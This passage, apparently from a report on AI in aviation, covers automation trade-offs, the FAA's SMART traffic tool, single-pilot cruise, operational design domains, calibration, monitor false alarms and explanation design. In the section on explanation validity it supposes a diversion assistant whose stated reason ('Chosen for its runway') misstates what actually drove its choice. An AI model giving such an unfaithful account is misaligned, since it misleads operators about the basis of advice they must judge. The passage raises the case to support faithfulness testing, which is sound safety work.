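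Onnasch and colleagues found that routine performance clearly improved with more automation. Workload also fell, though less consistently. But situation awareness got worse, as did performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that a designer can allocate tasks to improve routine performance and reduce workload, or to protect awareness and manual skill, but not both.

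In EASA's scheme, that boundary lies roughly between Levels 1A and 1B, well below the point where a system acts by itself. If the meta-analysis is right, much of the harm to the operator's awareness arises once the system starts to make recommendations, although regulators tend to worry most about systems that act. The Hanover results fit this only loosely, because coloured hints without a recommendation also seemed to mislead pilots, and the groups were too small to locate a boundary.

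The 18 experiments involved conventional or simulated automation rather than machine learning, and much of the evidence came from laboratory tasks. Onnasch and colleagues also combined the results by statistical significance, so a designer can use them to predict whether performance is likely to improve or decline, but not by how much.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether the trade-off appears in realistic work. They varied the degree of automation for trained nuclear plant operators in a control-room simulator and did not find the predicted pattern. They argued that designers of complex systems should not assume the trade-off. Control-room operators differ from typical laboratory participants in ways that could affect the result. They have years of practice, work in crews, follow written procedures, and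 have many sources of information besides the automation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). They objected that the nuclear study used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed awareness badly and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also thought that the operators' own ratings gave the trade-off some support. The missing routine measure seems the most serious problem, because an experiment that does not measure the gain in routine performance cannot show that it came without a cost. The reply weakens the counterexample but does not supply a realistic study in which trained crews show the effect.

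Skraaning and Jamieson later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that research on automation defines failure too simply. This matters a good deal for AI. In many experiments, the automation stops or gives a plainly wrong answer, and the researchers measure how long recovery takes. The Hanover assistant neither stopped nor gave a plainly wrong answer, since it worked as designed.

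Designers should treat the trade-off as a likely hazard and test for it with the intended crews. There is too little evidence to treat it as a law, and none of these studies establishes what happens with a learned system. Testing is most needed when a system moves from providing information to making recommendations, even if the operator formally keeps full authority.

### SMART: who has the final say?

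The FAA's new traffic-management tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), is a recent example of a system that makes recommendations. The FAA began limited use around Washington on 21 September 2026, ahead of a planned national rollout, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The first airports are Baltimore/Washington, Dulles and Reagan National, according to *Feds to debut AI air traffic tool at BWI, DC airports* (Zawodny, 2026).

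SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It uses these to predict where demand will exceed the capacity of an airport or a section of airspace, and it recommends changes to routes and departure times before the aircraft leave. FAA staff can consider those changes hours or days ahead. Transportation Department officials hope eventually to predict conditions up to six months in advance, according to Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. The FAA calls the system AI but doesn't explain in its fact sheet or contract announcement how much of the prediction comes from machine learning.

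The main users are traffic managers at the FAA's Command Center in Virginia, who balance traffic across the whole country rather than guiding individual aircraft. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) describes how officials there pass the recommendations on to towers and other facilities, and quotes a New York Times report that controllers can "heed or ignore" them. Airlines are users too. The FAA's one-page fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a shared view in which the agency and the airlines agree on routes and times.

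Officials have answered worries about the tool mostly by saying that people keep the final authority. That authority covers at least two decisions. One is separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. The fact sheet states that controllers remain responsible for separation, but SMART makes no recommendations about it, so this responsibility does little to catch a bad SMART recommendation. The other decision is whether to move a flight to a different route or time, and the safeguard there is the FAA's requirement that its personnel review each recommendation.

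The classification below applies EASA's levels to SMART as the author's own exercise, based on the FAA's public descriptions.

| Task | Who senses | Who decides | Who acts | AI level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast traffic, weather effects and capacity | SMART | Traffic managers judge whether the forecast calls for action | Nobody yet | 1A |
| Change a route or time before departure | SMART, which also recommends an option | FAA staff, in agreement with airlines | Airlines and controllers | 1B |
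| Keep aircraft separated | Controllers | Controllers | Controllers instruct pilots | Outside SMART |

SMART as a whole would therefore be Level 1B. The level is less certain for the larger system it belongs to, Flow Management Data and Services, which the FAA is buying from the same developer, Air Space Intelligence. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's contract announcement, says that managers use the system to adjust schedules and trajectories, but also that it uses predictive modelling "to orchestrate highly localized flight reroutes" around severe weather. Level 1B still fits if "orchestrate" means that a manager approves each reroute. If the software issues reroutes and managers step in only when they object, the system is at least Level 2A and the managers have a different job.

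The reviewer's role is in one respect much easier than the tower controller's in the HAIKU example, because a traffic manager with hours to spare can telephone an airline or ask a colleague. The volume of work is more likely to make the role unrealistic. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in the announcement that staff manage thousands of scheduling conflicts every day. A manager who spends two minutes on each recommendation gets through 240 in an eight-hour shift, with no breaks and no other work. With thousands of conflicts, managers would have to approve many recommendations in batches or at a glance, unless the tool picks out the few that need thought. If it does, they depend on it to flag its own doubtful recommendations.

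Abnormal days are harder to judge from outside. SMART updates its recommendations as conditions change, so during a line of thunderstorms a manager may be checking a plan that the system is about to replace. The FAA also wants SMART to make fuller use of existing airspace and create room for new airlines. A schedule planned closer to capacity leaves less slack if the tool fails partway through the day and managers have to reduce traffic using the older methods. The FAA describes SMART as a layer that works alongside its existing systems, which helps if staff still use those systems often enough to be good at them.

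Public criticism has mostly been about other things. Days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026). This is not only a commercial problem, because an airline that can't decline a changed departure time is not really agreeing to it. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports doubts about whether technology that an airline already uses will scale up to the whole country. Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), published on the day of the launch, reports that other critics say the $875 million programme won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

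The government replies that the AI is modest and will arrive slowly. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" and said that the tools would give controllers information and would not be "the most complicated AI" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Bedford argues that no FAA facility can currently see the whole national picture, and that small early adjustments prevent large delays later. He seems to have partly persuaded at least one critic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who said that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

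E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that Air Space Intelligence and Thales, which had competed for the work, both said SMART would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions. The developer's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, also describes the technology as commercially proven, which is some evidence that the forecasts are useful to airlines. But success with airlines does not show that a Command Center manager's review will work, because the manager has to weigh every company's flights against each other, while an airline dispatcher looks after only one company's. Duffy's assurance that the system only provides information is an even weaker safety argument, given how the Hanover pilots treated a recommendation they were free to ignore.

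### One pilot at the controls in cruise

SMART leaves its users' jobs largely in place and adds a reviewing task, whereas extended minimum-crew operations would take a pilot out of the cockpit for hours. On long flights today, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Under the proposal, an airliner would carry only two pilots, and one would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. Better cockpit automation, help from the ground and equipment to detect an incapacitated pilot would have to make up for the absent pilot. Airbus has worked on the idea for its A350, and Dassault has promoted it for its Falcon 10X business jet.

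EASA commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to lead a study of whether flying with one pilot on the flight deck could be as safe as flying with two, and published the results in 2025. The researchers took two-pilot operation as the baseline, examined the hazards that arise when one pilot leaves, and asked whether the proposed safeguards would bring the risk back down. This applies the task-allocation procedure to a crew. The second pilot constantly senses and checks things that no list of duties mentions, and the researchers had to find something else that could do that work.

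Fatigue turned out to be a problem for both pilots. The pilot at the controls spends long, quiet hours alone, often at night, and may become drowsy without noticing. The resting pilot may have to take over within moments of waking. People are groggy and slow to think after sleep, an effect called sleep inertia, so the resting pilot is least capable when the other needs help.

Pilot incapacitation is rare, and when two pilots are at the controls, the second usually notices and takes over at once. When only one is there, equipment has to detect the problem and distinguish a pilot who has collapsed from one who is sitting still. If it misses an incapacitation, nobody is in control, but frequent false alarms would keep waking the other pilot, who is meant to be resting. Even a trip to the toilet leaves the controls unattended, so the researchers had to treat it as a hazard.

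The loss of cross-checking may be the hardest to repair. When one pilot enters a new altitude or waypoint, the other confirms it, which catches many slips. Software can check whether an entry is possible, or whether it matches a clearance sent by data link. It is much worse at detecting an entry that is valid but not what the pilot meant. EASA's teaming objectives describe a Level 2B system that could do some of this cross-checking, because it would have its own picture of the situation and could question a poor decision.

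The study concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate a level of safety equal to that of two pilots. This finding covers today's cockpits and conventional automation. It does not rule out a future system, but whoever proposes one would have to prove that it is as safe as two pilots. EASA now wants to look first at how smarter cockpits could make two-pilot flying safer.

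Airbus has maintained that both pilots would remain on board and that any change would have to be at least as safe as current practice. That safety standard is reasonable, but the study found no way to meet it. Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, took the result as support for their long-standing demand for two rested pilots at the controls at all times, and they argue that cost is driving the concept. Unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so neither side's motives are good evidence of who is right. On the present evidence the unions have the better case, because their opponents need to replace the second pilot's checking and have not yet shown how.

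### Which roles professionals accept

EASA's 2025 survey on the ethics of AI in aviation asked 231 aviation professionals, the people who would have to do these jobs, about eight hypothetical uses of AI. They rated how comfortable they would be with each use, how far they would trust it, and whether they would accept it. The average answer was about 4.4 on a seven-point scale, which is slightly favourable, but about two thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of the eight uses. Their concerns included the limits of AI performance, accountability, privacy and the loss of skills, and they wanted strong oversight from regulators.

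Most respondents would work with AI in some roles and refuse it in others. The average does not show this, but it matters to developers, who cannot assume that people who welcome one tool will accept the next. The sample was small for an industry of this size, and people with strong views were probably more likely to answer.

A person's acceptance of a role is also little evidence that they can perform it. A traffic manager might willingly agree to review recommendations at a rate that nobody could sustain. Refusals may be more informative, because a pilot who rejects a role has often imagined a specific situation in which it would go wrong. A designer who asks about that situation may learn of an abnormal case that was missing from the task list.

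## Stating the system's limits in a form the operator can use

An operator can know a system's limits and still fail to recognise one when it matters. The Hanover pilots received an accurate warning about the assistant's inputs, but it described the software, so they had to work out what it meant once Hamburg had closed. A more usable warning might have read: "When a large airport closes, its traffic fills the nearest alternates. The tablet doesn't account for this, so ask air traffic control before you choose." Nobody has tested that wording, but it gives the pilot an event to watch for and an action to take.

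Most limits of learned systems need more rewording for operators than this one. Developers first state them in the operational design domain (ODD), which they write in engineering parameters because they use it to collect data and test the model.

### What a pilot can check from the cockpit

EASA's 2024 guidance uses a visual landing system made by the company Daedalean for light aircraft as a worked example. A camera in the nose photographs the ground ahead. A neural network finds the runway in each image and works out its geometry, and conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The pilot sees how far the aircraft is left or right of the approach path and how far above or below it, much as with a radio-based instrument landing system (ILS). The system is intended for hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. It only displays information,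 so EASA classifies it as Level 1A.

EASA lists six operating parameters for the whole system and adds brightness and contrast in the operational design domain (ODD) because they depend on the camera. The checks in the table are illustrative and assume ordinary light-aircraft equipment.

| Parameter | Can the pilot check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Yes | Altimeter |
| Time of day | Yes | Clock and published sunset time |
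| Distance to runway | Usually | GPS, or landmarks on the chart |
| Weather | Partly | Airport report and the view ahead |
| Glide slope | Partly | Guidance lights beside the runway, if it has them, or judgement by eye |
| Lateral deviation | Partly | Lining up with the runway by eye |
| Image brightness | No | – |
| Image contrast | No | – |

Limits on glide slope and lateral deviation are hard for the pilot to check because the system itself displays both values. If its estimate is wrong, a pilot who relies on the display may believe that the aircraft is within the limits when it is not. Checking them requires an independent source, and at a small airfield the only one may be the pilot's own eyesight.

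Limits on brightness and contrast are even harder to state in a form pilots can use. Human eyes adapt to glare differently from a camera, so a pilot may see the runway clearly while the camera's image of it has washed out. Telling the pilot to use the system only when "image contrast is adequate" would be useless.

If the operator has an instrument that measures such a parameter, the manual can give the limit in that instrument's units. If not, the designer can look for a visible condition that usually accompanies the problem. Suppose the low-contrast images in the developer's data come mostly from approaches towards a low sun. The rule for pilots could then be "Do not use when landing towards a low sun". The developer can test the rule on the same kind of data by counting how many poor images it fails to exclude and how many good ones it excludes. The rule will be cruder than the parameter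 it replaces, so it will probably forbid some approaches that the system could have handled. If no visible condition is a good enough substitute, the system has to detect the problem itself and alert the pilot.

Limits that depend on a combination of conditions, such as a low sun and a wet runway, are hard for pilots to use. Engineers can record exactly which pairs the model cannot handle, but pilots will not remember a dozen of them during an approach. It may be better to prohibit using the system whenever any one of these conditions is present, although it would then be available less often.

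The ODD also describes both the outer limits of conditions and how often they occur in the data. Haze might fall within the permitted weather but appear in only a handful of training images. A pilot can see the haze but cannot know that the training data contained little of it. Somebody has to turn that shortage into a rule, perhaps by setting a higher minimum visibility than the outer limit alone suggests.

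Controllers also need the system's limits stated in terms they use. The operational design domain (ODD) of a tower sequencing tool might specify arrival rates, runway occupancy times and wind components, while a controller thinks about which runway is in use, which exits are closed and whether a snowplough is about to go out. If closing one exit lengthens runway occupancy beyond the tested range, the instruction should mention that exit.

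### Recent work on defining the ODD

EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain (ODD) but does not prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a five-step method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The developer first writes the concept of operations, then tabulates the operating conditions for the whole system. Next, the developer breaks down the system's functions until it is clear which ones a learned model performs. The developer then derives the model's ODD from these documents, giving a range and a distribution for each parameter, and uses it to guide the choice of model inputs.

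The first step matters most for operators. Werner and colleagues want the concept of operations to include step-by-step scenarios that anyone involved can understand, whatever their technical background. Some scenarios must take the system outside the conditions it was designed for, so that readers learn its limits and what happens beyond them. An airline could write its pilot instructions from these scenarios with much less guesswork than from a table of parameters.

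The researchers applied the method to pyCASX, which uses neural networks to compress the data behind the collision avoidance standard ACAS X. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. This helps the engineers who choose and check the data, but it isn't evidence that pilots will understand the limits better. The extra detail may even leave more to translate into terms pilots can use.

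ACAS X also shows that designers can sometimes remove a limit instead of explaining it. The standard relies on precalculated data that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Compressing the data into neural networks saves memory but introduces errors. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct, so pilots do not need to learn where the network is inaccurate. This works because the original data provide correct answers to check the network against. A runway detector has no such data, because nobody can store the right answer for every image its camera might take.

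Terminology can cause mistakes too. In the car industry, "operational design domain" (ODD) means the operating conditions of the whole vehicle, which EASA calls the "operational domain". A supplier that works in both industries could deliver an ODD that omits the image-level limits EASA expects. The industry standards ED-324 and ARP6983 use the term much as EASA does, and Werner and colleagues expected them to appear in 2026.

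### What the system monitors for itself

Pilots cannot check every parameter, so under objective EXP-05 of EASA's guidance, the system should be able to monitor automatically whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution. For the landing system, checking the range could mean measuring each image's brightness and contrast. Checking the distribution is harder, because an image can have normal brightness and still look unlike anything in the training data. Daedalean's approach includes a detector based on ODIN, a 2018 method that slightly adjusts an image and the network's output scores to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

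Under EXP-06, the system should monitor whether its outputs are within specified performance limits. The correct answer isn't available in flight, so the monitor needs something else to check the outputs against. It could reject implausible results, such as a runway that jumps 50 metres sideways between two images, or compare the output with another sensor. EASA suggests comparing the landing system with GPS and, where available, ILS, but as part of the developer's continuing safety assessment, not as a warning to the pilot. The ILS comparison would also be possible only at airports where the pilot has less need of the camera.

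Objective EXP-04 is to provide an indication of confidence in the system's output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. Under EXP-07, the system monitors whether that confidence stays within a specified level.

None of these monitoring objectives mentions the operator, so a system could meet all of them by only writing to a log. Under a later objective, EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the monitors' outputs. Under EXP-19, operators should receive information on unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. Without a procedure, a pilot who sees a message such as "input outside ODD" during an approach has to work out whether to ignore the guidance, cross-check it or go around.

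The landing system disables its outputs when it detects unfamiliar input or estimates high uncertainty. The pilot then doesn't have to interpret a doubtful number, and can usually continue by looking outside in daylight and good visibility. But the display must make it obvious that the outputs are off, and distinguish this from simply having no runway in view. If the same system guided an autopilot, disabling its outputs close to the ground would be much more serious.

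The prototype display also lets the pilot check the guidance directly, by showing an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the system has detected. If the corners are in the right place, the guidance should be accurate, so the pilot can compare them with the picture and the view outside. The picture may also reveal glare that the pilot's own eyes had adjusted to. The check looks like a good way to catch a gross error, such as corners drawn around a taxiway, but a slightly misplaced corner on a distant runway would be hard to see.

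How much operators need to know about a system's limits seems to depend more on what a wrong output could cause than on the AI level. EASA expects Level 1A systems to need no explanations for operators beyond what existing design rules require, yet its Level 1A example has a corner display, uncertainty estimates and automatic disabling. These precautions fit the example's safety assessment, which assumes the system could contribute to failures classed as hazardous, the category just below catastrophic.

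There is little evidence on how well such monitors work. EASA's account of the landing system does not report how often the detector catches unfamiliar images or rejects familiar ones. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) presents a framework for developing, simulating and monitoring ODDs. But published aviation work seems further along in specifying ODDs than in measuring how reliably a system detects that it has left one.

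### Why a confidence figure can mislead

A pilot who sees "98% confident" on a display will probably assume that the guidance is right 98 times out of 100. That is true only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If the model displays 98% on 1,000 occasions and is wrong on 100 of them, it is wrong five times as often as the pilot expects.

Calibration needs its own test, because a model can be accurate overall and still overstate its confidence. EXP-04 and EXP-07 do not mention calibration. EASA's guidance calls it important in the section on surrogate models, which approximate slower engineering simulations. However, the definition given is circular, since it describes a calibrated model as one that produces "calibrated probabilities". A reviewer needs something more concrete, such as a table comparing stated confidence with the measured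 error rate.

A system's stated confidence can match its accuracy overall but overstate it in some conditions. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, each with 98% confidence, 9,000 in clear conditions and 1,000 in haze. If 45 of the outputs in clear conditions and 150 of those in haze are wrong, the total is 195 errors, or about 2%, so the confidence figure looks well calibrated. But in haze, when the pilot is most likely to rely on the guidance, it is wrong 15% of the time. Developers should therefore report calibration separately for each condition that operators can recognise.

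A model's confidence is least dependable when its input differs from the training data. Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as a blurred image, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as how a runway looks when partly covered by snow. The landing system estimates both, but developers can check those estimates only against data they have, and the most worrying inputs are ones they did not think to collect. Given a sharp, bright image of an unfamiliar scene, the model may produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

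Some limits do not correspond to any listed parameter. Daedalean's developers used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. EASA notes that these maps can expose undesirable shortcuts, such as relying on unusual runway markings or on objects beside the runway. If the airport repaints those markings or removes those objects, the network's performance could fall even though altitude, weather, brightness and every other listed parameter stay within range.

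Even a confident, correct output can be unsafe to follow. Suppose an airport has closed a runway for repairs, but it looks normal from the air. The landing system could locate the runway's corners accurately and guide the aircraft to it. The image would be clear, and uncertainty would be low because the model estimates where the runway is, not whether it is open. As with traffic at Hanover, the system never received the missing information. The operator's instructions therefore need to state that the system does not check for runway closures, because no confidence figure will show this.

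Developers are now offering tools that display uncertainty more prominently. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one such tool, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which was among the ten finalists in EASA's first "AI Olympics". The tool is meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty when making decisions. An airline considering such a tool should ask how often the options it presented as certain turned out to be wrong.

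### What false alarms do to trust

A designer can hide the confidence figure and flag doubtful outputs instead. This is easier to read, but the flags can also mislead. In a hypothetical example, a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Its monitor flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
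| Correct outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The monitor sounds excellent, yet only 90 of its 288 flags are real, which is 31%. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than real ones. In general, if a share *p* of outputs is wrong, and the monitor flags a share *d* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones, the share of flags that are real is:

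*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Improving the model without changing the monitor increases the share of flags that are false. If only 10 of 10,000 outputs were wrong, the monitor would raise about 209 flags, of which 9 would be real. The model would make a tenth as many errors, but about 96% of the flags would be false. To make half the flags real in the original example, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.9% without missing any more errors. In practice, a stricter threshold for raising flags usually means missing more errors.

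An operator who sees two false flags for every real one will learn to expect a false one. Whether the flags are still useful depends on what the operator has to do in response. A traffic manager who spends two minutes on each output would need about 333 hours to check all 10,000. Checking only the flagged ones would take under 10 hours and could find 90 of the 100 errors, so the flags would be very useful. If pilots had to go around after every flag, the same monitor would cause 198 unnecessary go-arounds, and pilots would soon be tempted to land anyway.

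Only about one in 970 unflagged outputs is wrong, compared with one in 100 of all outputs, so it is reasonable for operators to trust them more. But a missing flag can look like confirmation that an output is correct, and operators may stop checking and miss the 10 errors that remain. Suppose that an operator without a monitor would catch half of the 100 errors and let 50 through. With the monitor, an operator who properly investigates every flag lets only 10 through. One who investigates a random third of the flags and checks nothing else lets through 60 flagged errors and 10 unflagged ones, 20 more in total than without the monitor.

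Designers should tell operators roughly how many flags will be real and how many errors will get past the monitor, in units that match the job. At ten images a second, the landing system would process 1,200 images in a two-minute approach. A 2% false-alarm rate would then mean about 24 false flags per approach, unless the software combined the results over time. Real flags also tend to cluster, because haze affects many images in a row. A rate per image is therefore of little use to a pilot, and a reviewer should ask for the rate per approach, or per shift for a controller.

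### When should the operator not use it?

EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants what a system should not be used for. A reviewer should ask operators the same question, without letting them consult the manual. For each condition they name, the reviewer should ask how they would recognise it from their seat and what they would do if it arose while they were using the system. The reviewer can then compare the answers with the operational design domain (ODD) and the errors the developers found in testing. If several trained operators miss the same limit, the designer should first suspect that the instructions or display present it poorly.

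A pilot who understood the landing system might say: "I don't use it at night, on grass or in poor visibility. I don't use it if the runway picture is washed out or the corners are in the wrong place. I check that the runway is open, because the system can't detect a closure. If the guidance disappears, I fly by looking outside, and I go around if I'm not happy." A pilot can know these limits without knowing the term "operational design domain". A pilot whose only rule is not to use the system "when it shows low confidence" relies entirely on the monitor and has no defence against the errors it misses.

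## Designing explanations that help operators catch wrong advice

No monitor catches all wrong advice, so some will reach the operator without a warning. An explanation may then be the best chance of catching it, because a pilot who can see why the assistant recommended an airport may also see what it left out. But a plausible explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. Most experiments have measured whether operators like and follow explained advice, and few have tested whether professionals notice when that advice is wrong.

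### EASA's objectives, applied to a diversion

EASA wants explanations that are understandable, relevant, timely and valid, with a suitable amount of detail (“level of abstraction”). They are needed from Level 1B, and EASA's examples of Level 1B systems include an assistant that offers the best diversion option.

Suppose an airliner in cruise loses one of its hydraulic systems. Some of its brakes and spoilers stop working, so it needs a longer runway than its destination has. The crew has plenty of time, and the assistant shows this recommendation (the airports and figures are invented):

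> Northfield, 34 minutes away including the approach, is recommended for its runway. With this failure you need 2,300 m to stop, and Northfield has 3,000 m, a margin of 700 m. Westhaven is 12 minutes closer, but its margin is 100 m. You would land with 3.4 tonnes of fuel, including the final reserve of 1.2 tonnes. The crosswind was 12 knots in the 14:20 airport report; above 25 knots the recommendation would change. Traffic, runway closures and repair facilities have not been checked. Air traffic control can advise on traffic and closures.

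According to Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz of the German Aerospace Centre, pilots compare alternates using criteria that include distance, fuel on arrival and stopping margin. The wording also addresses questions from Zhang and colleagues' Hanover study, in which pilots asked whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Far more of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what each figure covered than wondered why the system recommended a particular airport (three pilots) or how it weighted its criteria (four).

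EASA's eight objectives for explanations apply to this case as follows.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | In the diversion example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for an explanation of each output | The recommendation needs one; the aircraft's position on the map does not |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | The fuel figure states that it includes the final reserve |
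| EXP-12 | Make explanations relevant, so that operators can judge whether the output is appropriate | The crew can compare stopping margins at both airports |
| EXP-13 | Set the amount of detail to suit the task, situation, expertise and trust | Cruise allows more detail than an emergency descent |
| EXP-14 | Let operators customise the detail, where the system has that capability | Pilots can hide the weather line, but not the "not checked" line |
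| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation is available | It appears with the recommendation, before the crew commits |
| EXP-16 | Provide more on request | Touching "Westhaven" shows how the failure affects braking there |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | The runway really did decide the recommendation |

For objective EXP-12, EASA suggests that an explanation might contain the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its reasoning, the factors it analysed, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. An explanation containing all of these would be too long to read in flight. The objective itself, that the operator can use the explanation to judge the output, is a better guide to what to include. It also justifies showing the factors the system did not consider, which are missing from EASA's list and which the Hanover pilots were not shown when they were choosing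 an airport.

### Reading time and timing

Two minutes later the crew smells smoke and starts an emergency descent. Time now matters more than stopping margin, so the assistant changes its recommendation:

> Westhaven, 20 minutes. Nearest usable runway. Stopping margin only 100 m. Closures not checked: ask air traffic control.

At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the 81-word cruise version takes 20 seconds to read and these 18 words take less than five. An aircraft descending at 5,000 feet a minute loses nearly 1,700 feet in 20 seconds, while its pilots are putting on oxygen masks, flying and talking to controllers. The short version leaves out fuel because there is plenty, and traffic because controllers will move other aircraft out of the way. It keeps the small stopping margin, the fact most likely to make the crew choose Northfield instead.

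EASA recognises that a detailed explanation takes effort to process and can hinder the operator in a critical situation, while a terse one may leave the operator without enough understanding. EASA also suggests that operators who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may want more. This is probably true, but a designer who followed it would give the least information to the operators least likely to check the system's advice. It seems safer to decide how much detail to give based on the consequences of an error and the time available.

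The designer can fix the amount of detail, let operators choose it in advance, or have the system adapt it within set limits. The change from an 81-word explanation to an 18-word one has to be automatic, because pilots won't open a settings menu when the cockpit is filling with smoke. The system therefore needs a signal that the situation is urgent. In the Hanover study, pilots selected the type of emergency themselves on the tablet.

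The right moment for an explanation depends on what the system is about to do:

- Before an action, operators need to know about anything that will affect the operation. EASA's example is a system that can lower the undercarriage. The crew should hear about it first because it changes how the aircraft performs, and a warning also avoids startling them.
- During an action, the system can explain strategic choices with longer-term effects.
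- After an action, it can give reasons that the operator had no time for, or asks for later, or needs in order to rebuild a picture of the situation.

EASA says that operators neither need nor benefit from real-time explanations in time-critical situations. This is reasonable for an automatic manoeuvre that is over in seconds, but not for advice. The crew has to accept or reject the Westhaven recommendation now, so they need the reason for it before they decide, although the full calculation can come later.

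Explanations on request, as in EXP-16, save reading time, but operators see them only if they ask. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that controllers value explanations most when they disagree with the AI or have to document a decision. When the advice matches their expectations, explanations are often unnecessary and may overload them. But the operator and the system can agree and both be wrong. A pilot who already had Hanover in mind would have had little reason to ask for more. The system should therefore show important omissions without being asked.

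EXP-17, on validity, is a single sentence, and EASA suggests no means of compliance for it. Validity is a particular problem for learned systems, because a separate piece of software often generates the explanation afterwards. Suppose the assistant is a learned model that favours Northfield because most past diversions in its training data went there. The message "Chosen for its runway" would then be false, even if every runway figure was correct.

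Developers can test for this. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, did so for a model that detects cyberattacks on drones. Their software ranked the inputs by how much each had supposedly contributed to an answer. They then replaced the top *k* inputs with realistic values from the training data and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer fell:

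drop = *p*(original case) − average *p*(case with the top *k* inputs replaced)

They averaged the drop over values of *k* from one to five. A large drop suggests that the explanation lists inputs the model used. For the diversion assistant, changing the runway lengths should make Northfield much less likely to rank first. The test does not show whether the advice is good, since a bad recommendation can have a faithful explanation.

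### Acceptance, trust and correct reliance

Researchers judge explanations by several measures that are easy to confuse. Acceptance is how often operators follow the advice. Stated trust is how they rate the system in a questionnaire. Correct reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers can fully measure it only if some of the advice is wrong.

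A hypothetical operator receives 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. For simplicity, we assume that rejecting right advice always leads to a worse choice and rejecting wrong advice always leads to a good one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 70 | 88 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | 5 | 9 |
| Total acceptance | 75% | 97% |
| Good decisions | 75 | 89 |
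| Wrong advice caught | 5 | 1 |

With the explanations, the operator accepts more advice and makes more good decisions, but catches one error instead of five. If rejecting good advice wastes ten minutes and following bad advice can lead to the loss of an aircraft, the explanations have made things worse.

Stated trust is no better a measure. EASA notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not, and should not, raise trust in the system. Acceptance can also fall when nothing is wrong with the advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* describes experiments in which controllers rejected 25% of their own earlier solutions when these were replayed to them as the system's advice.

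Nguyen and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one in the table. They asked 57 people, who had some experience of AI but were not professional operators, to judge 20 security alerts from a machine-learning system that was wrong on six of them. One group saw only the system's verdict, a second also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

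| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Correct self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Self-reliance here means how often participants kept a correct first answer when the AI's answer was wrong. Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy overall, but participants became much more likely to abandon a correct answer. They rated the chatbot slightly more useful and trustworthy than the dashboard, yet self-reliance was lowest with the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may have discouraged people from checking the evidence. The system erred far more often than an approved aviation system should, so aviation operators would have less practice at spotting mistakes.

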